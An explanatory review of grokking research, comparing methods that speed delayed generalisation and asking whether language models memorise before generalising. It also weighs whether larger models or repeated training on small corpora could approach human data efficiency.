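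*Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) proposes raising the learning rate only after the network has fitted its training set, because a high learning rate can make training unstable. The method, GROKtimizer, also adjusts the momentum at that point so that the weights shrink quickly. Networks trained with it generalised quickly on modular addition and on the addition of binary numbers, whereas training with Adam became unstable at the same raised learning rate. The gain therefore depends on combining the two changes, as well as on their timing.

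Another optimiser, Muon, orthogonalises each update, reshaping it to act with similar strength in many directions. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) removed parts of Muon in turn and traced its advantage over AdamW to this step. The result held for modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, and at several learning rates.

Comparisons between optimisers depend heavily on tuning. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser on modular addition. Muon reached 90 per cent test accuracy in 875 steps at its best setting, but ordinary gradient descent, once tuned, was within the range of the Adam and Muon methods. The paper's modification of Muon took 900 steps, which was no improvement.

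### Amplifying slow gradients

Part of the gradient changes from step to step, depending on which examples are in the batch, while another part keeps pointing in a similar direction. *Grokfast* (2024) assumes that the slow part contributes most to generalisation and strengthens it. One version keeps a running average ḡ of the gradient g and adds a multiple of it to each new gradient:

ḡ ← αḡ + (1 − α)g

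g′ = g + kḡ

The optimiser then uses g′ in place of g. The average changes slowly when α is close to 1. The value of k sets how strongly to amplify the average. A second version uses a plain average over a fixed number of recent steps. Both parts of the gradient are necessary, because using the slow part alone did not speed up generalisation.

The baseline network in *Grokfast* took 39,890 steps to generalise. Amplifying the slow gradients without weight decay made this about 13.6 times faster, at roughly 2,900 steps. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 made it a further 3.72 times faster, at roughly 800 steps, or about 50 times faster than the baseline. But *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) points out that the baseline had no weight decay, so the 50-fold figure combines the effects of amplification and decay. These effects can't easily be separated, because the same decay without amplification made training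 unstable.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for unified factored organisers, the method that *Are UFOs Real?* proposes. One version generalised 114 times faster than an unregularised network in the six of eight runs that did so. A version with weight decay was 12.3 times faster than a network that also used weight decay.

### Learning how to change the gradient

Instead of choosing which part of the gradient to amplify, NeuralGrok trains a second, small network to decide. This network receives the gradient g and gives each entry a share p of a fixed total. The new gradient is

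g′ = c × (p · g) / ‖p · g‖

where p · g multiplies each entry of the gradient by its share, and c fixes the overall size of the result. Zhou and colleagues held back one in 50 of the training examples. The main network trained on the rest, and every few steps the second network changed its weights to reduce the main network's loss on the examples held back. The final test used a separate set.

They compared the method with ordinary training and with both versions of Grokfast, all with a weight decay of 0.001. The figures are the steps needed to reach 95 per cent test accuracy:

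| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast, plain average | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b (mod 97) | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b (mod 97) | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a × b (mod 97) | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b (mod 97) | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e (mod 7) | Failed | 8,853 | Failed | 1,896 |

On the first four tasks, NeuralGrok was 1.4 to 3 times faster than ordinary training. Grokfast ranged from slightly slower to 3.2 times faster, far below the 50-fold speed-up originally reported for it. Grokfast's recommended settings may not suit these networks, and Zhou and colleagues found that its performance was sensitive to them. Their baseline was also not well tuned, since they tried only two strengths of weight decay and one prevented learning.

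NeuralGrok's advantage appears largest on the last task, which ordinary training failed to learn within a million steps. Ordinary training also learned this task when Zhou and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same size, without using a second network, so part of NeuralGrok's benefit comes from controlling the size of the updates. The table's step counts also exclude the work of training NeuralGrok's second network, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps.

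When the second network was trained on a different arithmetic task, it did not remove the delay on subtraction, even when the two tasks were closely related. Using NeuralGrok on a new task therefore requires training the second network again. Zhou and colleagues tested the method only on modular arithmetic.

### Removing the gradient along the weights

Once a network has fitted its training set, it can often reduce the loss further just by scaling up all its weights, which leaves its answers unchanged. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* removes that option by subtracting the part of the gradient g that lies along the weights w:

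g⊥ = g − [(w · g) / (w · w)] w

With two weights, w = (3, 4), and a gradient of (1, 2), removing the part of the gradient that points along w leaves (−0.32, 0.24). A small step in this direction changes the ratio of the weights but hardly changes their overall size. The updates therefore have to reduce the loss in some way other than scaling the weights, possibly by learning the rule.

In the reported comparison, this method generalised sooner than the best of several strengths of weight decay, and it has no strength setting to tune. Its training and test accuracy reached 100 per cent almost together, while networks with weight decay fitted the training set before they generalised. Stronger decay shortened this delay up to a point, but the strongest setting prevented full generalisation. The comparison is better evidence than one with an unregularised network, because the weight decay baseline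 was tuned.

### Tests against tuned baselines and on other tasks

*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) tuned both weight decay and Grokfast before comparing them with its own method, which controls the geometry of the network's internal representations. Generalisation took 27,200 steps on average with the best weight decay, 372,100 with Grokfast and 7,000 with the new method. Much of Grokfast's apparent disadvantage may come from its runs using a weight decay of 0.1, whereas the best decay on its own was 1. The new method's fourfold advantage over weight decay is also uncertain, because the runs with the best decay had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps.

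Two methods that each speed up generalisation do not always work well together. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added Grokfast to a method that shapes a network's internal representations. At Grokfast's standard strength, none of ten runs generalised. At a tenth of that strength, five of ten did, but no faster than runs that used only improved versions of the other method.

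The ranking of methods can also depend on how researchers measure speed, because a network may reach the required test accuracy and then lose it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way swung between nearly perfect accuracy and less than 5 per cent after first generalising. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* warns that a method that reaches the required accuracy first can lose its lead when accuracy must also stay high.

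Most of these comparisons use modular arithmetic, but *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) used images of handwritten digits and two tasks that require a network to combine a few relevant inputs, as well as modular addition. It compared Grokfast, removal of the gradient along the weights, and its own method, GrokAlign, which accelerated grokking most. All of the networks were fully connected, and even the digit task is very simple by current standards.

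## Do language models also memorise first and generalise later?

Transformers trained on a small set of facts can memorise the facts first and learn the rule behind them much later, if training repeats the set hundreds of times. It is less clear whether this also happens when a language model trains on ordinary text. In the two main studies, models improved on new material later than on related training material, but neither study shows that the models had memorised the training material first.

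### Why the question is harder for language models

In modular arithmetic, researchers know the rule, train the model on a fixed part of the table and hold back the rest for testing. None of this is easy in pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next word. The model usually processes most of its text only once or a few times, so it has few chances to memorise particular sentences. There is also no separate training set for each skill. A sentence that tests subject-verb agreement is never entirely new to the model, because almost every page of its training text follows the same rule.

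A language model learns many skills at once, and its training loss averages over all of them. If each skill improves suddenly but at a different time, the average can still fall smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looked for these sudden improvements in a model learning to add three-digit numbers. The researchers grouped training examples whose loss fell at the same time, and the groups matched the position of the digit the model had to predict.

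One example may depend on several skills, so they also divided each change in its loss among the directions in which the weights had moved:

change in loss ≈ Σ (g · b)(Δw · b)

Here g is the gradient of the example's loss, Δw is the change in the weights, and the sum runs over a set of perpendicular directions b. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Grouping examples by these separate contributions also showed when the model learned to carry a digit, which could not be seen in the total loss.

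*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar effect in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. In one version, the use of short and long stretches of context improved simultaneously. Another version improved on one length after another, and its overall loss fell much more gradually. Hidden jumps like these count as grokking only if the skill improves later on new examples than on familiar ones.

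### Combining facts after very long training

The clearest case of grokking in this area comes from a network trained on artificial facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer Transformer from random weights to combine facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" into "Barack's wife is born in 1964". They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each, trained the network on all 40,000 single facts and many of the combined ones, and tested it on combined facts they had held back.

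The network got over 99 per cent of its training facts right after about 14,000 steps, but its test accuracy had not yet exceeded 9.2 per cent. Test accuracy became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. By then, at a batch size of 512, the network had gone through its training set more than 1,100 times, whereas language-model pre-training may use a text only once.

The delay depended on the number of combined facts per single fact in the training set. It was very long at a ratio of 7.2, but at a ratio of 18 the network reached 96.7 per cent test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed enlarged the training set but did not reduce the number of epochs in the delay.

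Wang and colleagues explain this with the theory of circuit efficiency. A network that memorises everything must store each combined fact separately, which comes to 8.2 stored facts per single fact at the lower ratio and 19 at the higher one. A network that looks up the two single facts in succession needs at most two copies of each, whatever the ratio. Adding combined facts therefore makes the general method more efficient relative to memorisation, while adding entities increases the storage needed by both methods equally.

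Even after grokking, the network could not combine facts it had seen only separately in training, and it still could not after two million steps. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, but training did not push it to store a second copy of those facts in the upper layers. The same kind of network did generalise to such facts when the task was to compare two entities.

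*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) revisits the problem with a Transformer that reuses the same weights in several layers. On familiar kinds of data, a network that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as one that had. On this account, grokking fits memorised facts into a structure that already exists. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the second look-up formed mainly during the delay. The difference in architecture may explain the disagreement.

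### Delayed generalisation on film reviews

Natural text can also produce a long delay under unusual training conditions. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained one-layer Transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied the starting weights by ten, as in the *Omnigrok* experiments, and used weak weight decay and no dropout. The network fitted its training reviews while its test accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87 per cent.

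Zhu and colleagues found a critical dataset size for this task, but the change around it was gradual. Networks trained on too few reviews still reached about 67 per cent, and those trained on more reached about 80 per cent. Zhu and colleagues had to discard 90 per cent of a larger collection of Yelp reviews to produce a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation. When they used all of it, the network did both at the same time.

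They suggest that large language models rarely show grokking because they have abundant data and stronger regularisation. The experiments fit this explanation but cannot test it, because the networks classified reviews rather than predicting text. The delay also came from starting weights that were made larger than anyone would choose for a practical model.

### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira and colleagues studied ordinary pre-training in small language models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights. They trained each model for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of English web text and saved a copy every 100 steps. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other contains an error. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

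To imitate a training set and a test set, they reduced each sentence in a pair to a critical phrase, which contains the word that differs between the two sentences and the context needed to judge it. For "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase appeared word for word in the text used for the 2,000 steps, the pair counted as exposed, and otherwise as unexposed. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching it on the unexposed ones.

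They trained the 60-million-weight model three times, with these results:

| Type of sentence | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Delay in each run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun agrees with "this" or "these", set 1 | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Noun agrees with "this" or "these", set 2 | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Verb agrees with subject, set 1 | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Verb agrees with subject, set 2 | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, target not reached |
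| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences beginning "There is" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

Only these six of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs passed the filters. Most of the others were too easy or too hard for the models to cross the 80 per cent line at a measurable time. In their main analysis, Muckatira and colleagues then left out the one set that showed no delay, so the delay they report "across five grammatical phenomena" appeared in five of the six sets that qualified.

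To check whether group sizes alone explained the delay, they divided the pairs at random 1,000 times. In the five sets they kept, the observed delay was significantly longer than the random ones in 13 of 14 measurable runs. But this test cannot rule out that the exposed pairs were easier. Phrases in web text tend to contain common words, which a model may learn to handle sooner whether or not it has been trained on the exact phrase.

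The split also only imperfectly reflects what the model had been trained on. A pair counts as exposed from the start even if its phrase first appears at step 1,500, or if only the ungrammatical phrase appears. Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge that unexposed pairs may follow the same rules as many other sentences in the training data.

The models did change internally over this period. In one part of the network, for example, the noun "sketch" came to draw on "this", which determines the right form, instead of mainly on "Raymond". But the comparison starts at step 100, when the model was barely trained, and such changes would also occur in a model that learned grammar steadily without memorising first.

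### Why the smallest model was sooner

On most of the sets, the 35-million-weight model passed 80 per cent on unexposed pairs earlier than the 130-million-weight model. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less room to memorise and so may have to find general patterns sooner. Every size trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller model also processed more tokens per weight, about 5.7 by the end of training compared with 1.5 for the largest model.

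Research on model capacity gives some support to the idea that language models memorise first and generalise later. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. The researchers trained models on datasets of different sizes and found that models memorised more as the dataset grew, until it filled their capacity. With even larger datasets, models memorised less about their particular training texts and relied more on general patterns. Morris and colleagues call this the start of "grokking", but they compared separate models trained on different amounts of data. Their result shows that a shortage of capacity favours generalisation, but it doesn't show that a single model generalises long after memorising.

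By their estimate, the 35-million-weight model could store about 0.6 bits for each token it processed, and the 130-million-weight model about 2.3 bits. Neither could have memorised all its text, and the smaller model could have memorised a smaller share.

A simpler explanation is that the largest model trained at half the learning rate of the other two, which could have slowed it down. Muckatira and colleagues report three runs only for the middle size. The delay for one set varied from 300 to 900 steps in those runs, so a difference between single runs of the other sizes may be chance. Every model stopped training after 2,000 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the largest would have overtaken the others.

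Other evidence on network size is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks needed more film reviews to generalise, though only with inflated starting weights. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on combining facts, larger networks needed fewer training steps to generalise.

### A model with 7 billion weights

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, by Li, Fan and Zhou, examines a far larger model, OLMoE. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The study used ten copies of the model saved during pre-training, along with 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas: mathematics, computer code, common sense and organic chemistry.

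They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They then grouped training texts by when this happened and test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and matched groups with similar content. In these groups, the model began to answer the questions consistently some time after its loss on the related texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts whose loss levelled off later. The model also had to memorise more texts before it improved at mathematics and code than before it improved at common sense and chemistry.

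Li and colleagues use "memorised" very loosely. They chose the loss threshold in each area so that 20 to 25 per cent of the texts would pass before training ended. They tried thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0 in a check on the chemistry texts. If they measured loss with natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent. A model that had memorised a text word for word would give each correct token a probability close to 100 per cent.

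They also note that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it. They call this "memorization" of unseen data, but accept that other researchers might call it generalisation. A model that predicts an unseen text well has already generalised in the ordinary sense, so the delay may partly be between two kinds of generalisation, predicting similar text and answering questions about it.

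The saved copies needed extra training in following instructions before they could answer test questions. Muckatira and colleagues object that this makes it unclear how much of the delayed improvement comes from pre-training alone.

Li and colleagues propose a way to monitor generalisation without a test set. For each training text, they list the experts the model relies on in each layer, then count how many changes would turn one text's list into another's. After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, the lists for those texts became more alike, which suggests that the model was handling related texts more similarly. The lists for mathematics and code did not converge on each other, so the model was not simply starting to use the same experts for everything.

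The average difference between lists correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas, while training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently. These figures come from ten saved copies at most, and from fewer once Li and colleagues excluded copies saved before accuracy began to rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. The measure may be useful, but it does not show that generalisation replaced memorisation.

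### Telling grokking apart from gradual learning

Sean Goedecke, a blogger who discusses the OLMoE results, raises a more general objection in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*. He argues that language models obviously learn to generalise during training, and that they plausibly need to memorise some material before they can generalise from it, so ordinary learning will look like grokking.

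A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar examples rises at the same steady rate, with familiar examples always ahead. The delay between the two reaching any given threshold is

delay = lead on familiar examples / rise in accuracy per step

If an imaginary learner has a lead of 10 percentage points and improves by 2 points every 100 steps, the delay is 500 steps. That delay is typical of the grammar results, but this learner never memorises first or makes a sudden jump.

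A threshold can also make the timing look more definite than it is. In one run, accuracy on the unexposed "There is" sentences passed 70 per cent at step 800 and 80 per cent at step 1,400, so the choice of threshold shifted the measured time by 600 steps, more than the delay itself. Muckatira and colleagues also tracked how strongly the model preferred the grammatical sentence, which requires no threshold. For most types of sentence, this preference generally grew along with accuracy. The improvement is therefore real, but gradual learning would produce a steady improvement like this.

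*From Approximation to Emergence* defines grokking more strictly, as nearly perfect accuracy on the training set followed much later by nearly perfect accuracy on the test set. The experiment on combining facts meets this definition, but the grammar study does not, because its models were still reducing their training loss when they passed 80 per cent accuracy. For irregular past participles, the models took only about twice as long to reach that level on unexposed pairs as on exposed ones.

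Controlling what the model trains on would give better evidence. Researchers could insert randomly chosen phrases into the training text and leave out others of the same kind, so that the two groups differed only in exposure. In ordinary pre-training, the model keeps receiving new text, which alone could explain why a skill keeps improving after the loss on earlier text has levelled off. To rule this out, researchers could stop supplying new text once the model had fitted the inserted phrases. If it then generalised while repeating the same material, new examples could not be the cause.

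Looking inside the model can also help if it shows one method replacing another. Wang and colleagues altered the network's internal record of the first fact and checked whether the final answer changed. The alteration had little effect when the network had just fitted its training set, so the network was probably recalling the combined facts directly. The effect grew strongly during the delay, even though the training answers were right throughout. Neither pre-training study has shown a comparable switch from recalling particular texts to applying a rule.

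## Could much larger models learn from as little data as people do?

Larger language models usually learn more from each word of text than smaller ones. But the standard scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, implies that a model as large as the brain would still need far more words than a child hears if only its size changed. Under this law, even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data that a model of ordinary size needs to reach the same loss. Researchers have saved about as much data by changing how models train on a small body of text. The gap in text between language models and people is thousands of times larger than either saving.

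### What the scaling law says about size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the number of weights cuts the second term by 21 per cent, and doubling the number of tokens cuts the third by 18 per cent.

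The formula adds the terms together, so extra weights do not reduce the data term. Patel relies on this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* when he argues that an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten.

His calculation starts from a model with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget can pay for more weights or more tokens. The loss is lowest when

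α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term as large as that total. If D′ is the number of tokens it needs,

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The published exponents give a factor of about 8.5, close to Patel's figure. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They refitted the law to 240 training runs reconstructed from a published chart. Their exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1.

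Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, the size and data terms in its loss add up to about 0.16. An infinitely large model would have a size term of zero, so it could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens. That is 7.4 times less than Chinchilla used, but still more than 900 times Patel's figure of 200 million words for a person.

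A brain-sized model would reduce the data needed by less than an infinitely large one would. Patel guesses that the most advanced models have about 5 trillion weights. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one weight, the brain is 20 times larger than those models.

| Model made larger by | Data saving, published exponents | Data saving, re-estimated exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
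| 20 times | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinitely many times | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result, which is largely true under the formula. Whatever the value of β, the saving can't exceed e^(1/α), which is about 19 when α = 0.34. A thousandfold saving would require α to be below 0.145, less than half of either estimate.

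The saving depends more on the starting point. Developers often train small models on far more data than the best balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run. With the re-estimated constants, an infinitely large model could match a model with 8 billion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens while using about 175 times less data. Much of this saving comes from no longer keeping the model small. Patel's 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens are close to the usual balance of about 20 tokens per weight, so his tenfold figure is reasonable for the models he has in mind.

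### Stretching the law beyond the experiments

The original experiments covered models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person with 100 trillion synapses who hears 200 million words has two millionths of a word per synapse. The law already fitted badly in five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. Their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of models trained with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain this, and left the five runs out of their main estimate. Including them changes the exponents and lowers the estimated saving from an infinite model to 6.4 times.

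The law is also better at dividing a computing budget than at predicting results far beyond the runs used to fit it, and an infinite model is the most extreme case possible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to balance model size and data. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's loss predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the fitting runs and the test runs grew.

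A more basic problem is that when a model goes through its text only once, D measures both how much text it sees and how long it trains. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the data term to both the limited sample of text and the limited number of training steps, so their law can't show how much a model could gain from going through the same text again.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on models that trained repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens. Reducing the data raised the loss more for larger models, whereas the formula predicts an equal rise at every size because it adds separate terms for size and data. Size therefore helped less when data were scarcer, so the formula may overstate how far size alone can reduce the data needed. A formula that links the two terms fitted the results substantially better.

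Finally, the law predicts loss, which is not the same as skill. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people do, though people far outperform it on real tasks. A learner could therefore acquire a skill from much less data than the law implies if it learned only the parts of language that matter most. This possibility is consistent with the law, but the law is not evidence for it.

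### The catapulting proposal

Gwern suggests that people learn from little data because the brain is enormously oversized for what it has to learn, and that artificial networks could also learn from little data if they were trained differently. In this account, ordinary training quickly settles on a nearby solution made of memorised examples and statistical shortcuts, which works well on familiar material but keeps the network from finding the underlying rule. Very high learning rates would "catapult" the network out of such solutions, and lower rates would then let it settle into a better one.

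The network would have more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion. It would train on only about 100 million words, selected for variety and with duplicates removed so that memorising brings little benefit. The learning rate would rise and fall in cycles, perhaps with strong weight decay as well. Gwern doubts that weight decay alone would move the network far enough.

The scaling law predicts that such a model would be poor. With the re-estimated constants, even an infinite number of weights would leave a loss of about 4.3 after 100 million tokens, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla. Gwern also expects the network to look like a failure for most of its training, until many skills emerge together. He expects it to then remember few facts but handle unfamiliar problems well and resist adversarial examples. He sees parallels in people's poor memory for text and in the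 way children develop in spurts.

He calls the proposal speculative and suggests small-scale tests. In arithmetic, researchers could set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and look for a training method that makes accuracy on them improve faster as training grows. They could then look inside the network to see whether it uses a real method of calculation. For images, a small network trained by catapulting should resist adversarial examples much better than one trained the usual way. Many of these experiments would need only a single graphics processor.

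Gwern knows of essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion weights, or on cyclical learning rates in large ones. One pass through 100 million tokens with 100 trillion weights would take about a tenth of the computation used to train Chinchilla, so computation may not be the obstacle. Storing and updating so many weights would be difficult, though. A larger problem is that, under the theory, results would be poor until late in training, so a failed run could mean the idea is wrong, the settings were bad or the researchers stopped too soon. The evidence from grokking also gives the idea limited support, because in the small experiments on modular arithmetic, raising the learning rate after memorisation sped up learning on one task but destroyed progress on another.

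### Training repeatedly on a small corpus

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested a milder combination of large models, little text and strong regularisation. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. They first used a standard method, tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate for each model size but keeping weight decay at the customary 0.1. Too many epochs made test loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

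Much stronger weight decay removed that limit on size. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual strength. Test loss then fell steadily as the models grew:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of weights. The exponent is three times the one in the original scaling law, so extra size brings its benefits sooner, but the formula still has a floor. No single model trained this way should get below 3.43, however large it is.

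Kim and colleagues combined several models into an ensemble by averaging the scores they gave each possible next token. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model happens to learn different useful patterns from the same text. Consistent with this, ensembles worked best when each member trained for about twice the number of epochs, and with half the weight decay, that would have been best for a model used alone.

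Kim and colleagues converted these gains into a saving in data by estimating how many tokens the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Their best single model was equivalent to having 2.1 times as much data, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each was equivalent to 3.75 times as much. They extrapolated that an ensemble of unlimited number and size of models would be equivalent to 5.17 times as much.

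The final model does not have to be large. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained a single model with 300 million weights on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. When a single model served as the teacher for a new model of the same size, the new model outperformed it. Both methods need extra computation during training but no new human text.

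Kim and colleagues report a larger saving in data, 17.5-fold, for a model that already had extensive training. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Better settings for the full run would probably shrink the saving. That run used the original settings, and reducing the batch size alone had raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent when training on the 4 billion tokens.

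Batch size also matters in ordinary pre-training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained models repeatedly on a billion tokens and found that they did best with about 64 sequences per update, whereas developers of similar models typically use 512 or more. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the test loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Min thinks the noise in small-batch updates acts as regularisation. With batches of 16, however, the model overfitted.

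Min also joined the documents into new training sequences at every epoch, so the model never trained on the same sequence twice. Together with weight decay on the embeddings and shared weights for the input and output tokens, this lowered the loss to 2.946. The best number of epochs rose to 32 for the largest model and to 240 for the smallest, which had 153 million weights.

Hiding part of the input also helps. Xu and colleagues trained each model to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens randomly masked, which makes it harder for the model to rely on peculiarities of a particular passage. At 1.4 billion weights, this lowered the test loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data, on top of the gain from strong weight decay.

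Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. Q Labs is reporting on its own project, and part of the tenfold reduction in data may depend on how well it tuned the standard model.

| Method | Distinct tokens | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
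| One model, strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.1 times | Trained model |
| Ensemble of five | 200 million | 3.75 times | Trained models |
| Unlimited size and number of models | 200 million | 5.2 times | Extrapolation |
| Masked inputs, added to strong weight decay | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 times | Fitted scaling law |
| Q Labs ensemble, 18 billion weights in all | 100 million | 10 times | Developer's report |

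Multiplying these savings by the factor of 7 to 8.5 from the scaling law would count much of the benefit of extra weights twice, because the larger models and the extrapolation to unlimited size already include it.

### How much of the gap remains?

A hundred million tokens is roughly the amount of language a child encounters. If Q Labs is right, heavy computation can make that much text train a model as well as a billion tokens ordinarily would. The training sets of leading open models are at least 15,000 times larger than even a billion tokens. The BabyLM results suggest that this ratio overstates how much more efficient a learner would have to become to match people. But even if the true gap is only a few thousandfold, a tenfold saving is small by comparison.

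Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell at almost the same rate with extra data under all three methods, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. Their improvements therefore seem to reduce the data needed by a roughly constant factor at every scale, although they tested only four dataset sizes. A factor that grew with the amount of data would be more promising. With the measured exponents, reducing the avoidable part of the loss tenfold takes about 18,000 times as much data. If the exponent were twice as large, it would take about 130 times as much.

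Catapulting would have to produce a change of this kind to close the gap. The experiments on small corpora only partly test this, because their models were thousands of times smaller than Gwern proposes and did not use his cyclical learning rates. Min and Kim et al. also chose the number of epochs that gave the lowest test loss, so their results don't show whether test loss would improve again after much longer training.

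Long training with small batches is slow because it requires many updates, and each update has to wait for the one before it. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion distinct tokens, which would need about 214 epochs and 340 million updates. This would take 22.6 years on 6,144 graphics processors. Min presents these figures only as an illustration, because they go so far beyond the experiments. Gwern expects catapulting to face the same constraint and suggests using chips that complete each update faster, since adding more processors would not help much.

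### Learning from examples in the prompt

A trained language model can also learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. A model can look very efficient if we count only these new examples. Gwern includes in-context learning among the fairer comparisons between networks and people, along with an experiment in which a model learned an unfamiliar language from a book, and says networks do roughly as well as people in both.

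How well a model uses the examples depends on its earlier training. Hoffmann and colleagues tested models on exam questions in 57 subjects, with five examples in the prompt. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly, while Gopher, an older model four times as large, answered 60.0 per cent. Both had used the same amount of computation in training, but Chinchilla had trained on about four times as much text. The test relies heavily on factual knowledge, which five examples can't supply, so the scores reflect a model's earlier training more than its ability to learn a new rule.

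In mathematics experiments by Kim and colleagues, worked examples in a prompt were no substitute for training that changed the model's weights. With eight examples in its prompt, the original Llama model solved 28 per cent of the school-level word problems in a test set. After repeated training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, a single model solved 44 per cent with the same number of examples, and the ensemble of eight models solved 53 per cent. The original model is small by current standards, and a larger one would probably do better from the prompt alone.

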